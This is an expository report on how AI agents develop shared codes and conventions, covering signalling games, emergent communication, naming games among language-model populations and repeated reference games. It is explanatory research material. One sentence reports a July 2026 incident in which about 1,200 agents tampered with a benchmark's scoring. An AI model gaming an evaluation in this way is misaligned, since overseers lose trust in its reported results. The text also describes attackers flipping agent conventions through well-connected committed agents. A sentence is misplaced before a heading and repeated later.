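# How AI agents come to communicate, and what this does for human-compatible behaviour

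## What communicative competence is and how an AI system can acquire it

Communicative competence is the ability to use signals or language so that a partner understands the intended meaning, in context and for the purpose at hand. Linguists introduced the idea to describe people. AI researchers now study it in small neural networks that invent a code to win a game together, and in the large language models behind chatbots. This matters in practice because people mostly tell AI systems what they want in words, and a system that misunderstands them will do the wrong thing, however capable it is otherwise.

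Suppose someone writes to an AI assistant, "Can you book the usual place for Friday? My parents are coming." The assistant could parse both sentences correctly and still answer "Yes, I can" and do nothing, or reserve a table for one at the most popular restaurant in town. To handle the request correctly, it needs three skills. The first is shared reference, which means that a speaker (the agent that sends a message) and a listener (the agent that acts on it) use an expression to pick out the same thing. "The usual place" works only if the assistant knows where this person usually eats. The second is pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and what else the speaker could have said. The person doesn't ask for a larger table, but a listener who considers why they mentioned their parents will conclude that they need one. The third is conversational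 grounding, which means establishing that both partners have understood each other well enough to go on. The assistant could reply, "Rosa's, for three, at seven?" so that the person can correct the number before it books anything.

The American linguist and anthropologist Dell Hymes coined the term "communicative competence" in 1966, in reply to Noam Chomsky, who had separated linguistic competence (a speaker's knowledge of a language) from performance (the speaker's actual use of it). Hymes found this notion of competence too narrow and added the social knowledge of how and when to use an utterance appropriately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machines, between formal competence (producing correct sentences) and functional competence (interpreting an utterance in context). An assistant that answers the request "Can you summarise this report?" with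 only "Yes, I can" shows formal but not functional competence.

Much of the context that matters is common ground, which is what partners know or assume together and know that they share. In 1978, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined it more precisely as the set of propositions that the participants in a conversation have agreed to treat as true. An assertion is a proposal to add another proposition to that set. If C is the set of possible situations compatible with everything agreed so far, and the partners accept an assertion p, the new set is C ∩ p, the situations in C in which p holds. For example, accepting "My parents are coming" removes the situations in which the speaker's parents stay at home on Friday.

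Stalnaker's model leaves open how the partners know that an assertion has been understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argued that people ordinarily look for positive evidence of understanding, whereas many accounts of language use, including Stalnaker's, let speakers assume it unless they see signs of trouble. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. For Clark and Brennan, uttering the question was not enough for Alan to have asked it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of understanding. The listener may have noticed nothing, noticed that someone spoke, heard the words correctly, or understood what the speaker meant,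 and the speaker needs to find out which.

The most common evidence that a listener has understood is an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits. A next turn that doesn't fit can reveal a misunderstanding. When Groucho Marx tells Chico "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", Chico asks where he should meet him. His reading of the sentence is grammatical, but his answer shows Groucho that he took "meet" to mean "meet up with" rather than "be introduced to". The partners can stop checking once both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Booking a restaurant table that can be cancelled therefore needs less checking than booking a non-refundable flight.

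### Symbol grounding is something else

The word "grounding" also refers to symbol grounding, the link between a signal and the things in the world it stands for, and this second use causes much confusion. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem of symbol grounding in 1990, asking how words get their meaning from experience of the world when a dictionary only connects them to more words. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) discusses both uses together, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists five notions of grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic).

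Either kind of grounding can occur without the other. In Clark and Brennan's example, one person reads out part of a book's identification number, "F six two", the other repeats it, and the first confirms. This completes the conversational grounding, though neither person needs to know anything about the book. Conversely, a robot might pick up a cup whenever it hears "cup" but never check which of two cups the person wanted.

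Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns from text can have symbol grounding at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on linguistic form alone leaves out the connection to communicative meaning. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a connection inside models that nobody had trained for it. They traced it to the middle layers, where attention heads (components that draw information from elsewhere in the input) collect information about the environment and use it to predict the right word. The effect appeared in two modern architectures but not in an older recurrent one. Philosophers can still ask whether this link between words and a represented environment amounts to the link with experience that Harnad had in mind.

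### How a language model learns

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a language model as a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge collection of text from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. This error is −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula doesn't include a communication partner or a purpose for communicating.

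The result is a base model, which responds oddly in conversation. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

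Three kinds of further training matter here:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of good answers to requests. The model picks up the form of question and answer from them.
- Preference optimisation uses comparisons. People, or sometimes another model, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this straight from the pairs. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict the judgements.
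- Reinforcement learning with a reward lets the system produce outputs of its own, scores them, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a program that checks a mathematical answer. It may also come from a partner's success in a joint task, which is how agents can develop a code of their own.

These later stages can change a model a great deal with little computation. Türkoğlu reports that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. Lambert notes that this share has since grown considerably.

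### Three routes to competence

An AI system can acquire communicative competence in three ways. It can invent a code from scratch with other agents, learn human language from text, or start from a pretrained model and adapt it through interaction.

AI agents usually invent a code by playing a reference game, in which a speaker describes a target and a listener must pick it out from several candidates. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) describes the standard version, in which the speaker network sees an object and sends a string of arbitrary symbols, and the listener network uses the string to choose from a handful of objects. Both get a reward if the choice is right. The strings mean nothing at first, but over many rounds, training strengthens the habits of sending and choosing that work together, until the listener can reliably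 identify the object from the string.

Emergent communication is communication that agents develop through interaction, without being given its rules. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes it as learning with "no supervision on message content", but the experimenters still choose the game, the reward and the number of available symbols, and those choices shape the outcome. The result need not resemble human language. Mortensen found many studies that aimed at a single human-like property, but none that had tried to rederive human language as a whole. People may not be able to read the result either, since this sort of training, as *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) points out, optimises for completing the task rather than for human interpretability. "Emergent" is also used more loosely for an ability that appears in a pretrained model although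 nobody trained for it specifically. Mortensen's review excludes that sense, and so does this report when it refers to emergent communication.

Models absorb language from text during pretraining. In the weakest form of the third route, a rater compares two finished answers without taking part in the conversation. In the strongest form, the model talks with a partner over many turns and learns from whether the partner understood or whether their joint task succeeded.

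### The case for learning from interaction

Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, argue that learning from text alone leaves out the situated, interactive part of language, and that this causes many problems. They start from how children learn language. A child hears "bear-gone" just as a toy bear disappears, and can guess from the scene what the phrase is about. Later the child hears "ball-gone" as a ball disappears. The child compares the two occasions and learns "bear", "ball" and a reusable pattern, "X-gone". When a parent then says "gimme-bear", the familiar word helps the child to guess the rest.

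Beuls and Van Eecke use the psychologist Michael Tomasello's names for the two abilities involved: intention reading, which is guessing what the speaker intends, and pattern finding, which is generalising over utterances and their guessed meanings. A learner can guess wrong, as when a Flemish toddler who had heard "goed weekend" when leaving day care began saying it whenever they left the room to fetch a toy. Further conversation corrects such mistakes, because pairings of form and meaning that help communication get stronger and the others weaken.

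Pretraining gives a language model text without the situations in which people produced it. If a colleague mentions that the lab door was locked this morning, you infer that it is usually open, since otherwise the colleague would have had no reason to mention it. This inference depends on the colleague's reason for speaking, and Beuls and Van Eecke argue that raw text rarely contains clues to such reasons. They attribute four weaknesses of language models to this gap: fabricated statements, poor logical and pragmatic reasoning, a need for vast amounts of data, and biases copied from the text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, while a person has heard or read perhaps 200 million by the age of twenty, though they call the comparison virtually meaningless because the two kinds of input differ so much.

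Of these claims, the one about pragmatic reasoning has held up worst. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models at different stages of training. In one item, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" and the answer is either a plain yes or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what each reply is meant to do and why someone would choose it over the other. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged around 6 out of 10, and scores after preference optimisation were generally 8 or higher. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's explanations to the base model's in 73% of pairs, and the preference-optimised model's to the fine-tuned model's in 80%. However, the 32-billion-parameter base model beat its fine-tuned version, 57% to 43%. The judge was another language model, though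 it agreed fairly well with human raters. A bigger reservation is that the test asks models to explain remarks made to someone else, while an assistant has to respond to remarks addressed to it. Even so, these results make it hard to maintain that text teaches nothing about why people say things.

The claim about data is easier to test directly, and the results so far are mixed. BabyLM is a yearly contest to train language models on at most 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced a new interaction track for models that learn from a teacher. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, 2025) reported that some entries in that track beat the best methods of earlier years, but so did some in the ordinary strict track. For 2026 the organisers dropped the separate interaction track and let entrants in the strict tracks use feedback from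 a teacher model (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Training on conversations hasn't shown a clear advantage. The small dialogue-trained model in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) did worse than the contest's interaction baseline on almost every task, scoring 65.5% against 77.7% on one grammar test. However, the baseline had the full BabyLM data to learn from, so the type of text may not fully explain the gap.

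Beuls and Van Eecke call for agents to communicate about a scene in front of them, which none of these models had. In one of their experiments, simulated agents with sensors meet in pairs before a few objects. The speaker names one of the objects, making up a word such as "demoxu" if it has none. The listener points to an object, and the speaker shows whether the choice was right. Each agent then adjusts the word's meaning, which it represents as ranges of its own sensor readings. Through these exchanges, the population settles on a shared vocabulary. The experiment is a demonstration of principle, and they do not offer it as a replacement for current language models.

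They also concede that their argument weakens as models take in images and sound and train on rewards from outside the text. They then worry about the reward. The number of times a shop door opens is a fair measure of how busy the shop is, until the owner pays staff to maximise that number. A reward for good communication could fail in the same way, and one possible result is language drift, in which a model's language moves away from ordinary human use during training.

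On this evidence, interaction probably matters less for acquiring a language than Beuls and Van Eecke supposed, and more for using it with a particular person. For example, an assistant cannot learn from web text which restaurant a family calls "the usual place."

### Human-compatible behaviour

Human-compatible behaviour serves what people intend, and people can understand, predict and correct it. The phrase recalls the title of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which is about AI and the problem of control. An assistant that books the right table by a lucky guess has served the person's intention, but the person could not have predicted the choice and would not know how to correct the assistant next time.

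AI researchers often define alignment as training models to act in accordance with human intentions. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper on human-agent interaction, objects that in practice those intentions are rarely complete, stable or possible to specify in advance. The person with the visiting parents may not have thought about a time yet. If this is normal, training cannot settle everything beforehand, and the agent has to learn some of what the person wants during the conversation. Assistance games, formal models in which an assistant serves a person's goal without knowing at first what the goal is, start from the same observation.

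The thesis to test is therefore that better communication helps a system act as people intend. This is plausible but could be false in several ways. A system could use its understanding of a person to deceive them, as a con artist does. Two agents may communicate flawlessly in a code that no person can follow, which makes them harder to predict and correct. People may also trust a fluent assistant more than its actions deserve. So researchers have to test the thesis by comparing what a system did with what the person wanted, not by judging how smoothly the conversation went.

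With more states and signals, the rule no longer guarantees a perfect code. ## How agents without a shared code come to share one

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version of this problem in his 1969 book *Convention*. In a Lewis signalling game, the world is in one of several states. A speaker sees the state and sends a signal, and a listener sees only the signal and acts. Both players win if the listener performs the one right act for that state, and lose otherwise.

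Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2. The speaker sees which door it is behind and flashes light A or light B. The listener sees the light and opens a door. Two codes work perfectly: A for door 1 and B for door 2, or the reverse. Lewis called such solutions signalling systems. Whichever one the players settle on is a convention, a way of using signals that works because the members of a group all follow it, though another would have worked as well. The players can also get stuck without a code. If the speaker flashes lights at random, the listener has no reason to pay attention, and if the listener ignores the lights, the speaker has no reason to stop flashing them at random.

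Players who can talk beforehand will pick a code. *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, studies players who can't talk beforehand and who learn by a simple rule. The speaker has an urn for each door, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The listener has an urn for each light, containing one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the urn for the door or light it has just seen, then puts the ball back. If they win, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn, and if they lose, the urns stay the same.

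Write V(j, x) for the number of balls for signal x in the speaker's urn for state j. In state j, the speaker sends x with probability V(j, x) / (V(j, A) + V(j, B)), and a win with that pairing turns V(j, x) into V(j, x) + 1. Both players add a ball after the same wins, so the listener's urn for x always holds V(j, x) balls for act j. Four numbers therefore describe the whole game. Here is how five rounds might go:

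| Round | Parcel behind | Light | Door opened | V(1, A) | V(1, B) | V(2, A) | V(2, B) | Chance of winning the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 58.7% |
| 5 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 62.5% |

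The win in round 1 is luck, but it makes both players slightly more likely to pair A with door 2. In round 2 this tendency makes the listener more likely to open the wrong door, and the loss leaves the urns as they were. The win in round 3 pairs B with door 1, which fits the tendency from round 1, since a listener who takes A to mean door 2 can use B for door 1. If play continued until each urn held 20 balls of one kind and 1 of the other, the chance of winning would be about 91%.

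Later luck doesn't cancel out early luck in the long run. Argiento and colleagues explain why by looking at the difference V(1, A)·V(2, B) − V(1, B)·V(2, A). It is zero when the lights carry no information about the parcel, and its sign shows which of the two codes is ahead. In the table it goes from 0 to −1 after the first win and reaches −8 after the fifth round. They proved that whenever the difference favours one code, learning on average pushes it further in that direction. The state without a code is therefore unstable. With probability 1, the share of wins approaches 100%, and each of the two codes takes over in half of all games.

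*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the result in terms of information. A signal m carries log₂(P(s | m) / P(s)) bits about a state s. Once a code has settled, seeing light B raises the probability of door 1 from ½ to 1, which is one bit. After round 5 in the table, the same light raises it only to ¾, and the average information in the signal is about 0.19 bits. B acquired its meaning through chance choices that succeeded, without anyone telling the players what it meant.

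With more states and signals, the rule no longer guarantees a perfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that success still rises on average, but that learning can settle on a code in which one state has several signals while several other states share one. With three equally likely states and three signals, players might use two signals for the first state and one for both of the others, and would then succeed at most two thirds of the time.

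These simple learners also treat every message as a whole. In Freeborn's example, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One speaker learns to signal the type of clothing and another the colour. An ordinary urn listener learns four unrelated combinations of signals, although an outside observer would see a code made of two meaningful parts. If the listener loses the colour signal, it cannot use the clothing signal either. Freeborn got listeners to understand the parts by reinforcing each part separately. People in comparable experiments reuse parts without such help, so whether a code has human-like structure depends on the learner as well as the game.

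### Neural networks in reference games

Urns work when there are only a few possible states, but a photograph could show almost anything. Neural networks can respond to images they weren't trained on, so researchers have them play reference games. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes variants in which the listener has to reconstruct the target or may ask the speaker for more information before choosing.

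*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard version of the referential game. A pretrained vision network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The speaker receives the target's numbers, passes them through its own trainable layer, and produces a message one symbol at a time. The listener receives the message and the candidates' numbers, but isn't told which candidate is the target. It passes the candidates' numbers through its own trainable layer and picks the candidate that best matches the message.

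Neural networks normally learn by tracing an error backwards and adjusting each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. This works because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. But a speaker either sends a symbol or doesn't, so the listener's error can't be traced back through the message to the speaker's weights in this way. The usual solution is a rule called REINFORCE. In its simplest form, the speaker minimises −R · log π(w), where π(w) is the probability it gave to the symbol w that it sent, and R is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. Suppose a speaker gives three symbols probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, happens to send the third, and the listener chooses correctly. A single update with a step size of 1, applied directly to the scores behind these probabilities, would raise the third symbol to 46% and lower the others to 31% and 23%. After a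 failure nothing would change, as with the urns. The listener is easier to train, because training can show it the right answer and adjust its weights in the normal way.

Agents trained like this usually succeed at the game, but research in the late 2010s, reviewed by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, showed how little their codes resembled human language. People tend to use short words for common things, but some of the codes did this only when experimenters added a pressure for brevity. Human languages that use case endings to mark who did what to whom also tend to rely less on word order, and some agents did not reproduce this trade-off. Researchers still disagree about how far the codes combine reusable parts to describe new things. "Natural language does not emerge 'naturally' in multi-agent dialog", a 2017 paper by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, describes a game in which the listener had to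 question the speaker about an object the listener couldn't see.

The most troubling of these early results was that the agents' messages might not describe the objects they were shown. In 2017, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues suggested that their agents' symbols stood for general properties of the objects in pictures. A year later, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni trained agents on real photographs and then showed them images of random noise. The agents could still tell each other which image was the target. Words like "dog" and "bicycle" can't distinguish one image of noise from another, so the messages must have carried something else, most likely low-level features such as the brightness of pixels. The agents also represented two avocados as if they had nothing in common, so a code like this may have no word for "avocado" that a person could learn.

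### Agreeing with each other and losing touch with the picture

Kouwenhoven and colleagues repeated the noise test in 2024 with a modern vision network, and again the agents did better than chance. To find out why, they measured representational alignment, the degree to which two systems agree in their internal representations. They ranked pairs of photographs by how similar the speaker's representations of them were, did the same for the listener, and checked how closely the two rankings matched. During training, the speaker's and listener's representations became more aligned with each other but less aligned with what the vision network had extracted from the photographs.

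To stop this drift, they added an alignment penalty to the training objective:

L = (1 − r(speaker, listener)) + (1 − r(speaker, image)) + (1 − r(listener, image))

Here r is the alignment between two sets of representations. The two image terms are essential because agents can satisfy the first term perfectly while drifting away from the images together. With the penalty, the agents stayed close to the images and succeeded just as often, and their messages scored higher on a common measure of structure. But they did no better at telling apart deliberately tricky pairs, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree, and they could still communicate about noise.

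This last result indicates that drift is not the whole explanation for the agents' ability to communicate about noise, since the ability remained after the drift was removed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest tentatively that the penalty makes the agents represent even noise more alike, which would help them to communicate about it. The noise test shows that a code can carry features that no person would mention, but the same code may also carry some recognisable ones. The study does establish that agents can agree with each other, and keep their representations close to the picture, without describing the picture as a person would. The penalty requires access to both agents' internal representations, which people in conversation don't have.

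### What pushes a code towards human habits

Two agents that talk only to each other don't need a common code. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, had pairs of agents move around a small grid and pick up the more valuable of two items together, though each could see the value of only one. The agents exchanged one of four symbols at every step and succeeded more than 95% of the time. But an agent failed when it played with an exact copy of itself. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's signals but not its own, so the pair used a different code in each direction. To fix this, the researchers proposed training agents with several partners and sometimes pairing them with copies of themselves.

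In November 2026, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested such pressures more systematically in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In their game, two agents from a population look at the same scene, and the speaker picks one of 100 symbols to single out an object. The speaker scores each symbol by how well it fits the target minus how well it fits the other objects, because a symbol that fits everything in view can't single out the target. When the researchers removed this comparison, success with scenes of ten faces fell from 97% to 38%. After each interaction, the speaker learns by REINFORCE, and the listener learns which object was right. The listener also learns to imitate, becoming more likely to use the symbol it has just heard when it is in the speaker's position.

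To see which of these features mattered, they compared populations of ten agents on the faces, after two million interactions. They measured how often two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene, and how many symbols made up 95% of all messages:

| Population | Success | Same symbol for the same scene | Symbols in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents switch roles and imitate | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
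| Agents switch roles without imitating | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| Half always speak, half always listen | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

Agents had the most trouble forming a shared code when each was fixed as either a speaker or a listener. A listener that never speaks can learn every speaker's private code separately, so the speakers have no pressure to adopt the same one. Adding imitation to the fixed-role population hardly helped. An agent that has to take both roles benefits from reusing what it has heard. Agents also succeeded less often when they stayed with one partner for many interactions in a row. In a test with everyday photographs, a thousand agents agreed about as much as ten did when each had the same amount of practice, and their success was only slightly lower.

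Researchers on language evolution also consider newcomers an important pressure on a language, because patterns that are hard to learn tend to disappear if every generation learns from limited examples. Toquebiau and colleagues added a new listener to populations that had already reached 95% success. The newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions on average to understand agents that hadn't imitated each other, but fewer than 5,000 where imitation had been strongest. This shows that a more conventional code is easier to pass on. However, they did not replace the agents generation after generation, so they did not test whether doing so makes the code more conventional.

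Agents can also share a code whose categories differ from people's. The researchers found that symbols corresponded to combinations of facial attributes. Symbol 71 went with smiling, young, blond-haired faces, and symbol 93 with grey-haired men who were not young. People can roughly understand these categories, but the categories reflect which attributes occur together in a collection of celebrity photographs. Because each message was a single symbol, the experiment could not show whether the agents would have developed anything like grammar. Role-switching, imitation and a variety of partners get agents to agree on a code, but there is much weaker evidence that these methods make the code mean what people would mean.

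### The naming game with language models

Language models already share a language with each other and with people, but they may still have to agree on things it leaves open, such as what to call a new project or procedure. Researchers study this with the naming game, which the AI researcher Luc Steels introduced in the 1990s. In its minimal version, every agent starts with an empty list of names for an object. Two randomly chosen agents meet, and the speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if it has none. If the listener knows the name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. For example, a speaker with the names "lum" and "tep" meets a listener with "tep" and "rik". If the speaker says "tep", both keep only "tep". If it says "lum", the listener now has three names. Across a population, the number of names first grows, then the names spread, and finally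 one replaces the others.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adapts the game for language models. Both agents choose a name at the same time from a fixed list of letters. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt describes the rules and the agent's last five interactions, and presents the letters in random order. It doesn't mention a population, so each agent has a reason to match its partner but none to seek a wider consensus.

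Populations of 24 agents, with ten letters to choose from, settled on a single letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 did so by the fifteenth round, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged. A simple theoretical model predicted this process well, which suggests that agents need little sophistication to reach a convention.

With every model, populations settled on some letters more often than others, rather than on each about equally often. Some of this reflected preferences that individual agents already had. With the whole alphabet available, agents overwhelmingly started with "A", and the population settled on it. With ten letters, two of the four models showed a preference at the first choice and two didn't. So the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, between which none of the four models had a detectable preference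 at the start, and the populations still favoured one of them.

They traced this bias in Llama 3.1. An agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split. After one success, agents nearly always repeated the winning letter, and after one failure they nearly always switched to their partner's. The two letters stayed in balance until the third interaction. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over likely histories, the agents now chose M 56% of the time. Other agents then encountered M more often and succeeded with it more often, and the small preference grew into a consensus.

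Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias can emerge among agents that appear unbiased in isolation. The agents do appear unbiased in their first choice, but the results suggest that each one already had a bias in how it responded to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory couldn't detect. Interaction produced the histories that revealed this bias and then amplified it. Anyone testing models before release can in principle find such a bias by giving a single agent the right histories, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly.

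The researchers also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents who always used the other. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. With language models, the figure ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) for one version of Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. These extremes aren't strictly comparable, because those Llama 3 populations were larger and their agents had shorter memories. But the favoured letter was harder to dislodge than the other, and Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

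### Group size and who talks to whom

With only 24 agents, chance still has some influence on the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; journal publication 2026) simulated populations far too large to run with live models. An agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers extracted the probability of each word in every state from four models, including GPT-4o. Simulated agents then chose words using these probabilities, and the researchers checked that they behaved like live agents.

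They used eleven pairs of words from a test for stereotypes, such as "his" and "her". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified individual agents' preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. For "her" and "his", agents from all four models started out almost identically, but groups from two models converged on "her" and groups from the other two on "his".

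Larger populations settled on the favoured word more often, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose it. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. The threshold was two agents for one word pair with Llama 3.1, but about 10,000 for another with Qwen.

The reason is similar to why a thousand coin tosses give a steadier average than ten. In a small group, a few lucky matches can put either word so far ahead that it wins, much as in the first rounds of the parcel game. In a large group, such accidents cancel out, and the agents' average response to their histories decides the matter. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with an equation. If xₖ is the fraction of agents in memory state k, then

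dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Nothing in the equation is random. Every very large population that starts with empty memories follows the same path and ends in the same place. In a few cases with Llama 3.1 the path led to no agreement at all, and both words stayed in use.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the particular words matter less than the mechanism. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) offers some evidence on newer models, including GPT-5 mini, using opinions instead of names. It measures how likely an agent is to adopt an opinion given how many others hold it, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In this setting, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' built-in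 leaning towards one opinion tended to shrink.

In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, any agent could meet any other, which is unusual in practice. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues placed the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. As a real case near the lower end of this range, they point to an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while tampering with the scoring of a benchmark.

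Agreement usually took longer when agents had few neighbours, in one case twelve times as long. But of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o populations of 100,000 always settled on "she" when everyone could meet everyone, and always on "he" when each agent had four fixed neighbours. So even when a population is certain to settle on a particular word, which word it is may depend on who can meet whom.

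The network had a much larger effect on how well conventions resisted committed agents. Where a few agents had many connections and most had few, it took a median of 16% committed agents to overturn a convention when they were placed at random, 3% when they held the best-connected positions, and 35% when they held the least connected. An attacker could therefore overturn a convention by placing committed agents in well-connected positions, without hacking any agent or sending anything suspicious. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in populations where everyone could meet, so the earlier experiments probably make conventions look more robust than they are. With Llama 3.1, though, the favoured word was harder to overturn on a network.

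### When the convention comes from the model

A convention, in Lewis's sense, could have been different. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) applies the same requirement to norms. A regularity counts as a norm only if the members of a group maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another, and if similar groups can settle on different regularities. Driving on the left qualifies because other countries drive on the right, but the race among high-frequency traders to react faster does not, because competition drives every such market towards the same technical limit. Because the winning letter varied between runs, the letters that emerged among 24 agents were norms by this standard, if only weakly. The words that emerged above the threshold were instead what Anagnou and Salge call "social scaffolding", in which agents influence one another but only one result is possible.

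A reasonable objection is that in some of the cases Flint and colleagues analysed, the losing word was stable too. A large population that started out using it would have kept it, and it would have worked just as well, but agents that start with empty memories never reach it. Anagnou and Salge consider this case and exclude it because they are interested in which outcomes similar groups actually reach. For people who have to live with the result, it matters more whether they can change it. If both words are stable, a developer can choose the convention by starting the agents off with it. If only one is stable, the population will tend to drift back to the word the model is biased towards, as the Llama 3.1 agents did, and people would have to keep correcting it.

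An advantage of a fixed outcome is that anyone with the table of probabilities can predict it by running the simulation before deploying the agents. They can't infer it from an agent's first answer, or assume that a test with ten agents will hold for ten thousand. Calling the result an agreement is also misleading. When ten thousand people settle on a word, their number gives the word some authority, because each of them could have held out for something else. A consensus among ten thousand copies of one model is much closer to a single disposition repeated ten thousand times, because the copies all respond to the same history with the same probabilities.

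Flint and colleagues call these outcomes collective misalignment, which seems too strong for what they observed. In their game, "straight" and "gay" are labels to match on, and a population that settles on "gay" hasn't shown that its agents would treat anyone differently. The concern is choices with consequences, such as the prices that autonomous pricing agents set. The naming game is a limited guide to those choices because, as Anagnou and Salge point out, the experimenters told the agents what was at stake. A purchasing agent instructed to "get a good deal" while also being helpful to the supplier's agent has no score of +100 or −50, and its behaviour depends heavily on what its training has made it treat as important. The experiments also used copies of one model at a time, with no people among them, so they don't show whether a person who kept using a different word would win the agents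 over or end up using theirs.

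## Shared names formed over repeated conversations, between models and with people

In the naming game, agents choose from a list of ready-made names. When people need to talk about something that has no name, they start by describing it, and after several mentions they have usually shortened the description to a name of their own. Researchers study this with repeated reference games, in which the same partners refer to the same items many times. Pairing a person with a model in these games also tests whether the two can arrive at a name together, which the naming game left open.

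Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran an experiment that many later ones copy. Two students sat with an opaque screen between them, each with the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric shapes. A tangram may look like a bird or an ice skater, but it has no agreed name. One student, the speaker, had to get the other, the listener, to rearrange a randomly ordered set of cards to match the order of the speaker's set, quickly and accurately.

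When pairs repeat the task, their descriptions shrink fast. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who needed 54 words and six turns for one figure on the first trial, 11 words and two turns on the third, and four words and two turns on the sixth. Accuracy also rises. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on how machines match descriptions to tangrams, cites a 2025 experiment in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds.

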